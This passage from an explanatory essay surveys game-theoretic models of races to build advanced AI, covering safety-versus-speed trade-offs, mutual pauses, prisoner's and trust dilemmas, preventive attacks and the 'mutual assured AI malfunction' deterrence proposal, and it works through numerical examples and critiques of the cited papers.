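Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but only the runner-up's e appears in the calculation. Even a leader that didn't mind who won would run a 70 per cent risk if it knew that its rival regarded second place as ruin. If the leader were more careful, the rival would win while taking no precautions. A responsible company could use this argument to justify racing, and it would be valid if the company was right about its rival.

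How much care teams take also depends on how widely their capabilities vary. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, the teams tend to be far apart, so cutting corners gains them little. When µ is close to 0, the teams are about equally capable and none of them takes any precautions.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If e is 1, µ is 2 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, two teams take full precautions but five run a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Each of the five has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge.

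### What developers know about each other

In real life a developer may not know how large the gap is. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. A company could be in the latter position if it knew exactly how many engineers and chips it had, but not how hard the problem was. For two teams, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

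| What each team knows | Risk if e = 1 and µ = 2 | Risk if e = 0.5 and µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing already has an even chance of winning. Cutting corners would improve that chance only slightly, and would endanger a victory the team might have had anyway.

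A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and more care if it is strong. A disaster is therefore likely only when both teams are weak, because otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins. When all capabilities are public, strong teams also take risks if they discover that they are close in capability, which happens more often than both teams being weak. The chance that both teams are in the bottom tenth of the capability range is 1 per cent, while the chance that they are within a tenth of the range of each other is 19 per cent.

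Public knowledge can also reassure a leader. In the right-hand column of the table, a team that is at least 0.5 ahead takes full precautions if it knows about its lead. If it knows only its own capability, even the best possible team chooses a safety level of 0.67, because it knows that it is ahead but not by how much. The results in *Racing to the Precipice* are therefore more mixed than its abstract, which states without qualification that information increases the danger. It is always safest for teams to know nothing, but when e and µ are low, knowing everything can be safer than knowing only their own capability.

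Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the original model, in which the team with the higher score always wins. In their version, a team that leads by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 86 per cent if m is 6, and almost certain victory if m is 20.

In the plotted example, with e at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. Below that, a team gains little by cutting corners to get slightly ahead of a close rival, so learning that the rival is close does less harm. Learning that the rival is far away still makes both sides more careful. Higher decisiveness also usually makes the race itself more dangerous.

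So people who expect an intelligence explosion have the most reason to worry about a close and well-publicised race, because they think a small lead could be decisive. But nobody knows what m is for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that it is hard to quantify, so they illustrate it with history. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of success. The United States then spent far more on building the bomb and less on safety relative to performance. This fits the model, but by 1942 the United States was also at war, which would by itself explain much of the secrecy and haste.

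In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. This is closer to real AI development, where several companies run powerful systems before anyone has finished. Each team's care then does less good, because the other team may be careless anyway. When nobody knows any team's capabilities, e is 1, and both teams' precautions count equally, each team takes half as much care as it did when only the winner's tests could cause a disaster (unless it was already at or near the maximum).

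A closer race can raise or lower the risk in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). Two rivals learn over time and decide whether to use a technology now or wait until they know how to use it safely. If they are only moderately hostile, or the trailing side is not very capable, that side doesn't use risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing side is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety while behind, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety work can help less than expected, or even backfire, because states respond by taking more risks.

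#### Secrecy and openness

Secrecy can increase the danger, even though these results might seem to favour it. It can leave a government believing that it is far behind, which is when it takes the most risk in the version of the model where teams know only their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a case where secrecy may have helped. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, apparently because its rivals did not know how far it had got.

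In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom argued that sharing source code and scientific results could narrow the gap between developers around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that caused a delay. For example, if publishing a technique cut the lead in the first model from 0.3 to 0.1, with e at 0.5, the risk of disaster would rise from 40 to 80 per cent. Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals. A safety method that doesn't slow development helps whoever wins, and a developer that convinces others of its good intentions may reduce their e.

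Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, which models a technology race with shared risks, describes a pact in which the leader gives the laggard some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. The leader gives up part of its advantage but gets a promise of restraint in return, which a company that only publishes its methods does not.

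### Governments that could wait

Companies that compete for customers may have little choice about continuing, but a government could decide to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when pausing work on superintelligence would be in a government's interest. They are replying to critics who say that a moratorium cannot work because each country would gain by breaking it.

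Their model has two governments, each of which can race or pause. If a racing government wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing government wins there is none. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap is how far one country is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W.
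- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be. It is worth −C to both countries.
- The technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck there is. The chance of winning follows the same formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with m equal to 1/σ.

The Armstrong model can already represent preferences in which a catastrophe is far worse than any victory is good, although Roussel and colleagues present C as an addition that allows this. If you rescale the payoffs so that catastrophe is worth 0 and victory is worth 1, Armstrong's e becomes W/(1 + C). A government that believes in total victory (W = 1) but thinks a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (C = 1) has an e of 0.5. The pressure to race therefore comes from how large the competitors believe the prize is relative to the danger.

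There are four possible worlds, which differ in what the two governments end up doing. In the "Preemption" world, both race, and no other outcome is stable. (The name refers to reaching superintelligence first, not to preemptive attack.) In the "Trust" world, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, and each government wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the country behind it races.

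Suppose the countries are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. By the paper's formulas, the outcome is Preemption when C is 1, Trust when C is 3, and Safe Harmony when C is 10. If C is 3 but one country is 0.2 ahead, the outcome is Subversion, in which the laggard races and the leader pauses. If both behaved alike, the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning. Racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance from 12 to 38 per cent, which it considers worth the risk. The leader pauses anyway because it is still likely to win safely.

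#### When the believed prize shrinks or luck matters more

A government compares what it gains by racing with what it gains by pausing. If its rival pauses, it prefers to pause too when C is greater than

W × L × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) / 0.15 − 1,

where L is its chance of losing if both behave alike. There is a similar formula for when it would pause even if its rival raced. For two equally capable countries, L is 0.5, and the two thresholds are:

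| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.59 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.81 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.76 | C above 2.2 |

In the first row, a government that puts C at 1 has an even chance of a safe win if both countries pause, so pausing is worth 0.5. If it races alone, it has an 82 per cent chance of winning. A risky win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, so racing is worth about 0.57, and the government races. If W falls to 0.7, losing safely is worth 0.3. Pausing is then worth 0.65 and racing 0.63, so the government prefers to pause as long as its rival does.

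A weaker belief in dominance therefore makes a mutual pause possible but doesn't guarantee one. With W at 0.7 and C at 1, the government would still race if it expected its rival to. The two countries have moved from Preemption to Trust, where each still has to convince the other that it will pause.

More uncertainty has a similar effect. When σ doubles to 0.2, a developer that races while its rival pauses has a 68 per cent chance of winning instead of 82 per cent, so racing is no longer worth the danger. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that governments will be more inclined to race as they become confident that it is.

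That interpretation is doubtful. Somebody always wins in the model, and σ only affects who. If there were a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence was impossible, the expected gains from racing and from pausing would both halve, and the better choice would stay the same. Greater confidence that superintelligence is possible would encourage racing if racing were expensive in itself, since a government might not spend heavily on something that probably won't work, but the model doesn't include that expense. In the model, governments race more when they are confident that extra speed will decide the winner.

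"Pausing" is also a slightly misleading word for the alternative, because when both governments pause in the model, one of them still builds a superintelligence, but does so safely. The model therefore describes a choice between careful and hasty development better than it describes a ban.

The 15 per cent risk is loosely based on surveys. In one, 38 to 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. This figure strongly affects the result, and not only in the obvious direction. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost to speed, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.59 to about 2.9, so governments would race in more situations.

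Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year. Both show concern, but not how governments weigh the danger against the prize, and belief in the prize may have grown just as fast. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.

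### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back. Diplomacy in a trust dilemma therefore needs to give each government convincing evidence that its rival is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government with that evidence would see a good opportunity to race.

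Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give a simple condition for telling the two apart. The first country to build AGI gets A, the second gets B, and both pay a cost c if either has accelerated its work at the expense of safety. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

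(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma, if the left-hand side is smaller than c. The left-hand side is what a country gains on average by being the only one to accelerate.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If c is 2, both countries accelerate. If they came to believe that second place was worth 5, the gain would fall to 1.5 and they could agree to be careful. They could also agree to be careful if they came to believe that c was 3.

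In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country is enough to inflict the full harm on everyone, even if the careful country finishes first. Once one country accelerates, restraint by its rival prevents none of that harm, so the rival always accelerates too. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint still helps because the careful country may win safely. Their model therefore has outcomes, unlike the RAND model, in which a country pauses regardless of what its rival does.

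Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in repeated rounds. In ordinary repeated games, players often cooperate because they can punish cheating later. AGI makes this harder because its arrival ends the game, after which no one can punish. So cooperation is easier when AGI seems far away and careful work brings good returns in the meantime.

In the example above with c at 2, if each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives and the chance of AGI is 10 per cent in each round, countries will stay careful as long as careful work brings in at least 0.04 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 per cent, careful work has to bring in at least 0.4 more. A company that tells a government AGI will arrive very soon may therefore make that government less willing to cooperate, even if the company also warns about the danger.

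A more pessimistic RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and other large-scale risks that build up over time. Repetition can help in the earlier RAND model but makes things worse in this one, so governments can't assume that a long race will give them time to learn to cooperate.

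#### The case that racing defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who use the prisoner's dilemma to justify racing haven't worked out what their own assumptions imply. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and draws three conclusions.

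Rivals would have reason to go to war to stop the project. Losing control of the AI would be catastrophic, since a system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's. Loss of control would also be more likely, because such a lead requires progress too rapid to check properly, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue. Finally, the few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would have as much power over their own country as that country had over others, so an American victory could end American democracy.

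If these dangers are serious enough, even the country that expects to win would prefer that nobody raced. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a payoff table in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. But the numbers are only illustrative, and this threshold depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. At 9.9 it would need to be 91 per cent confident, and above 10 the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman claim that their analysis holds even if countries only mildly prefer mutual restraint. They are right that the game would still be a trust dilemma,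 but one that requires almost complete trust would be very hard to solve.

They also give an example in which a rational government would race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back if inspections or other evidence lowered its estimate for China to less than 10 per cent.

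Inspections to check whether a rival was keeping its promise might also reveal that it was only slightly behind. Armstrong and colleagues found that this can be the most dangerous thing for a developer to learn. Inspectors would avoid some of that danger if they checked whether a forbidden project existed without publishing how close each country was to succeeding.

Some of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe might not deter the leaders who decide whether to race. A president or general secretary who expected to control a superintelligence might see a concentration of power at home as an advantage. The danger of losing control of the superintelligence is harder to dismiss because it threatens the leader too, but it will only deter a leader who believes it is real.

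### Inputs nobody has measured

Across the models, developers become more reckless, or at least no more careful, the larger they believe the winner's advantage will be. This is the best theoretical support for the fear that believing in a first-mover advantage is dangerous. But the models share this result partly because nearly all of them assume that taking risks makes a developer faster and that developers take risks in order to win.

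None of these papers measures how much speed a developer gains by giving up safety. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety given up gains one unit of speed. Roussel and colleagues use 15 per cent for both the danger of racing and the speed it gains. In reality, skipping a test that takes a day might be far more dangerous than skipping one that takes a week. Abraham and colleagues point out that haste could slow a country down if it caused small accidents and a public backlash. The figures of 70 and 40 per cent therefore show the effect of changing one belief in a race where everything else is fixed, and are not forecasts.

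The results about information also depend on how decisive a small lead is. Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how governments value winning, losing and catastrophe. Researchers could ask officials about these values, but officials might not answer honestly, and might not know their answers until they had to decide. The models of states treat each country as a single rational player, but an American government that wanted to pause would have to restrain several companies, each in a race of its own.

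It is also unclear whether people who believe in a bigger prize also believe in a bigger danger. Roussel and colleagues let W and C vary separately, and Abraham and colleagues say their model leaves out a possible link between reward and risk. Katzke and Futerman argue that the prize and the danger must rise together, because anything powerful enough to dominate the world is also dangerous to its owner. If W rose from 0.5 to 1 while C rose from 1 to 3, W/(1 + C) would stay at 0.25, so the stronger belief in dominance would not make anyone more reckless.

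But officials can believe in the prize without believing in the danger. If C stayed at 1 while W rose from 0.5 to 1, the ratio would double to 0.5. In the two-team race with a gap of 0.3, the risk of disaster would then rise from zero to 40 per cent.

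## Why a state might attack or sabotage a project before it succeeds

A company that is losing a race can hurry or give up, but a government can also try to stop the leader by hacking its computers, bombing its data centres or threatening to do so. In Root's game, the United States and China both choose sabotage. A real attack on a nuclear-armed country could kill millions of people, though, so a government would need a very strong reason to launch one. The most likely reason is that it expects to be at its rival's mercy soon and doesn't trust the rival's promises about how it will behave then.

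### The commitment problem

War is puzzling because both sides could have agreed beforehand to the same transfer of territory or power and saved the lives and money. James Fearon set out this puzzle in 1995 in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thirty years before he wrote about AGI and nuclear weapons. One of his answers is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength, so they misjudge what a war would bring. Another is the commitment problem, in which a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength against a rival, so the rival may prefer to fight now.

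Suppose an older power and a rising power have something worth 100 to divide this year, and another 100 next year. If they fight this year, the older power has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the winner takes everything in both years, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The older power can expect 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 from a war, and the rising power 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 120 and 80.

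But next year the rising power will have a 95 per cent chance of winning. It can then demand the whole 100, because the older power would expect to lose 5 by fighting. So if the older power keeps the peace, it gets at most 100, all of it this year. It would gladly accept another 20 next year, but it has no reason to believe the rising power would keep a promise to hand that over. It therefore attacks, and both countries can expect to do worse than they would have under that deal.

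Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause such wars. In the example, if the older power would still have a 40 per cent chance of winning next year, it could insist on getting at least 30 then. Peace could bring it 130, so it would have no reason to attack. It would attack only if its chance were about to fall below 20 per cent.

People who hold the first-mover belief expect an extreme version of this. They think power will shift further and faster than it ever has, and that it won't shift back. The United States might promise to leave China alone after building a superintelligence, but Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind a country with a decisive strategic advantage, because international pressure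 would no longer work on it. As a possible exception, he says the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to make a new AI without that rule. But Washington may not want to limit itself that much, and China would need some way to check that it had.

A government deciding whether to attack can't count on a dominant rival to show restraint, though the rival might. Delaney points out that a country able to defeat every rival might still decide that it wasn't worth the trouble. A confrontation would take resources away from a booming economy and sacrifice trade, and any nuclear weapons that survived would endanger its cities. But Aschenbrenner's argument would not reassure a Chinese official who read it. Rendall and colleagues note that he seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a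 preventive war, and could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government.

### When an attack would look worthwhile

A government that distrusts its rival still has to decide whether attacking is better than waiting. As a simple illustration, it should attack only if

q × a × L > K,

where:

- q is the chance, as the government sees it, that the rival will dominate if nobody interferes.
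- a is the chance that an attack would prevent this.
- L is the loss from being dominated.
- K is the cost of attacking, including retaliation.

If L is 100, a is 0.5 and K is 20, the government should attack if q is above 0.4. But if K is 200 because the attack would almost certainly start a nuclear war, q would have to be above 4. A probability can't be greater than 1, so the government shouldn't attack, whatever it believes about the rival.

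| Kind of attack | a | K | Attack if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Open strike with a modest risk of nuclear war | 0.5 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Open strike that almost certainly brings nuclear war | 0.5 | 200 | No possible value |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that covert sabotage can be attractive even if it will probably fail, because the state loses little by trying. They also illustrate that nuclear weapons don't rule out an open attack. If a nuclear war counts as a loss of 200 and a strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting one, this adds only 20 to K. A government convinced that its rival was about to dominate the world might accept that risk.

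The rule leaves out time. Suppose q is 0.5, and in a year the government will know for certain whether the rival's project is going to work. Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 5. If the government waits, it will attack only if the project is going to work, which happens half the time. If an attack next year would still have a 50 per cent chance of success, it would then be worth 30, so waiting is worth 15. But if the rival is moving its computers underground and an attack next year would have only a 20 per cent chance of success, waiting is worth nothing, and the government does better to attack now. A government that expects to lose its chance to attack can therefore start a war before it has good evidence that the project will work.

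An attack may also only delay the rival. A six-month delay is valuable if the attacker can use it to catch up or negotiate, but otherwise it only postpones the loss. The victim may decide that it needs superintelligence more than ever, hide its next project better, and treat the attacker more harshly if that project succeeds. The people deciding whether to attack may also weigh L and K differently than their citizens do. A ruler who expects a foreign superintelligence to remove him from power might take risks with his country's cities that their inhabitants would not.

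### What the RAND study found

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine the decision to launch a preventive attack and ask how continued rapid progress towards AGI would affect international stability. RAND later published a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark (2025) lists in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows the race well and has a stake in it.

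1. The expected shift in the balance of power
2. How well the various preventive strategies would work
3. What those strategies would cost
4. Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable

The expected shift depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will cause explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up. These beliefs together make up the first-mover belief, but a leader could hold some without the others. For example, a leader might think that AGI will make its first owner very rich but that everyone else will have it two years later.

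How well an attack would work depends on what it takes to build AGI. If a project needs enormous amounts of computing power in a few places, losing those sites could stop it. An attack would achieve much less if the work could continue at many smaller sites. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. An attacker would then have to hit more targets, and hit them harder, which would also increase the danger of a wider war.

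The fourth variable explains why a lead in AI doesn't frighten every state equally. Conflict here includes excessive demands that a rival might make once it was stronger, even if it never used force. Britain would also be far behind an American superintelligence, but it is not expected to bomb American data centres. China has much more reason to think that the United States would use its strength against it.

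Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. In their view, leaders would take the gamble only if they expected a decisive, irreversible shift that would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could prevent the shift without starting a general war, which could destroy them anyway. This judgement is based on three scenarios, so it is too imprecise to distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 10 per cent one. It also concerns only military action, and a covert cyberattack might be much more likely.

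Burdette and Demelash also think that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. A state that already had AGI would know from experience what it could do, and might have new weapons that made an attack easier and more likely to succeed. People who worry about preventive war usually imagine an attack by the state that is behind, which would have to act on a forecast, against a country that may already be stronger. An attack by the leader could still come before anyone had built a superintelligence, because AGI is much easier to achieve.

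### The trouble with convincing leaders

Clark concludes from the study that leaders who believe advanced AI may become very powerful are more likely to consider attacking a rival's project. This is uncomfortable for experts, who normally think they should tell governments how powerful AI may become. They could instead say little and hope that the AI turns out to be stabilising when it arrives. Clark admits that most people would call that crazy, but he doesn't think the case for informing leaders is ironclad.

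*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. This is some evidence that the belief affects people's choices, but it doesn't show that the belief led them to want this, because people who already favour tough policies may find the belief more appealing. The response they wanted also wasn't necessarily an attack.

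Leaders who are kept ignorant would do little to prevent an accident with a technology they considered harmless. They might also find out in the middle of a crisis, with no time to think. It might be better to explain to them which claims are well supported and which aren't. A minister can learn that AI may transform the economy without also hearing that whoever builds it first will rule forever. The second claim seems much more doubtful, given the evidence on nuclear retaliation and slow factories.

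Even an accurate warning that a superintelligence might escape human control could increase the danger. A government that took the warning seriously would have more reason to slow its own project, but also a reason to attack a rival's project that it thought reckless, even if it fully trusted the rival's intentions. In the rule above, a government could add the danger of an escape to q × L, because a rogue AI would threaten it as much as a hostile one.

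### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could be useful. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which they compare to the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. Because each state knows this in advance, none makes the attempt.

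Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states even if the rival kept control of it, because the rival could then do what it liked to them. If the rival lost control, everyone would be in danger. They therefore expect governments to act before the project is finished, by means ranging from covert operations against the training of an AI model to physical damage to the infrastructure. Deterrence through the threat of such attacks is one of three parts of their strategy, alongside keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with other countries.

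Delaney separates the paper's prediction from its recommendation. The paper predicts that sabotage, or the fear of it, will stop any country from building a superintelligence alone. It recommends that governments make this stand-off stronger and more stable, because that would let the United States and China advance slowly and safely together. Someone could accept the prediction and reject the recommendation, for example because they think states will sabotage each other and that this will end very badly.

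The threat of attack deters a country from racing only if it outweighs the prize. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 to a country, and a successful attack by its rivals would destroy the project and impose a further loss of S. If the chance of a successful attack is m, the expected value of racing is (1 − m) × 100 − m × S. If S is 20, racing is worthwhile unless m is above about 83 per cent. If S is 200, a 34 per cent chance is enough to deter the country.

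Mild sabotage deters a determined racer only if it is almost certain to work. A threat of war deters at much lower odds, but the country making the threat would also suffer from the war and may not mean it. Belief in a first-mover advantage makes deterrence harder because, although it makes rivals more willing to attack, it also makes the leader more willing to run the risk.

### Whether the threat would work

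The best-known reply is *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded in April 2025 with a blog post, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The same month, David Abecassis asked on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website what would have to change for the idea to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered the critics. Delaney's essay on deterrence combines all these arguments with some thoughts of his own, without attributing each one.

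One objection is that the threat isn't credible. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A developer could also move to hardened underground sites or spread its training over many places. Defenders of MAIM reply that computing power is still very concentrated and fairly easy to damage, and that building bunkers takes time and money, which helps the rival catch up. Sabotage might also make a developer doubt its own models and hesitate to use them for military purposes.

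That reply is reasonable for today's data centres but may not be for future ones. It also doesn't remove the danger of retaliation. AI infrastructure is connected to the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a strike the attacker considered limited might look to the target like the start of a general war.

#### Seeing what a rival is doing

A government can only threaten a project it knows about. Delaney thinks China will watch American AI closely, and that American companies probably won't be secure enough to prevent this. But predicting what a new AI will do to the balance of power is harder than stealing the plans for it. He adds that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, an American success could take China by surprise.

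MAIM works best if AI progress takes months or a few years. If AI improved more slowly, nobody would gain a decisive advantage, so sabotage would be unnecessary. If it improved within days, rivals might not notice until it was too late. Experts also differ about when the danger would be greatest. The collection by Kreps and colleagues considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid race itself.

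#### Knowing when to act

An AI project gets slightly more dangerous with each new data centre and each longer training run, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable once it happens. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war. A country could take advantage of this by advancing in steps that each seemed too small to fight over. Even the start of an intelligence explosion is a matter of degree, so it would not be a clear red line.

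The defenders answer that a threat can work without a clear threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft and is more careful as a result. A country could also show where its limits are by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone fired missiles.

The aircraft example is less comforting than it seems. Both sides can see a plane on radar, and the pilot can turn round, but a government can't see how capable a rival's unfinished AI is. It also may not be clear how the rival could back down in a way that others could check. Gradual escalation is more likely to work, but the victim has to recognise the early attacks as a warning, and it might mistake them for ordinary espionage.

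#### A shorter fuse

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM, a system of mutual sabotage, would make war more likely. Each side would examine the other's AI projects with near-paranoia, looking for the moment to strike. He and his colleagues wrote that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also disputes the comparison with the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on each side's second-strike capability, which made a first strike hopeless, while MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first.

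The threat of attack might also encourage the haste it is supposed to prevent. Mazarr points out that a country that finishes its superintelligence before the attack arrives can stop the attack. A developer who fears sabotage therefore has a reason to work quickly and secretly. A commentary for the Lowy Institute similarly argues that nuclear-style deterrence fails when the winner takes everything, since each side would rather launch an unsafe AI than let the other launch first. But the commentary goes too far when it says that ignoring the danger of extinction is rational. As the race models show, that depends on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with losing.

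The disagreement affects how governments should protect data centres. Burdette and Demelash want data centres that are hard to destroy, because an attack that won't work isn't tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making AI infrastructure more resilient. But MAIM depends on data centres being vulnerable to sabotage, so a government can't follow both approaches. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even oppose the strictest computer security, so that rivals could monitor a project and stop it without missiles.

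#### Putting odds on it

Delaney gives his own probabilities for the case in which the United States leads and China objects:

- 70 per cent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence
- 60 per cent that, if so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months
- 60 per cent that, if so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war

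Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. The same figures imply, though he doesn't say so, a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States refuses to back down. The chance of war would be lower, because some of those cases would involve only cyberattacks, which the United States might put up with. But the 17 per cent includes all the most dangerous outcomes, and it isn't much smaller than the chance that MAIM works.

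These are one person's guesses, and others would guess quite differently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper about how the United States could reassure its rivals, notes that writers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. It puts Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme.

### Would nuclear powers fight over a computer program?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack, besides the complacency of politicians who think superintelligence is science fiction. An attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and the obvious alternative, striking data centres, could be suicidal because the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. It is also hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Unlike soldiers massing on a border, engineers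 training a model look much the same whether it will write software or overturn the balance of power.

AI might also make war less likely. It could ease tensions by making countries richer, help them monitor arms agreements, and give leaders better advice in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which would address the commitment problem. But a frightened government would need that help before its rival became dominant, and it would have to trust the AI providing it.

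States have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons don't make leaders completely cautious. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

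Fear could also cause a war that neither side planned. If a government suspects that AI might help an enemy find its submarines and mobile missiles, it may be quicker to use its weapons in a crisis, even if the suspicion is wrong. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the enemy's cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, and so expect to win a war that it would lose. Commanders would make these judgements under time pressure, with more AI-generated information than they could check.

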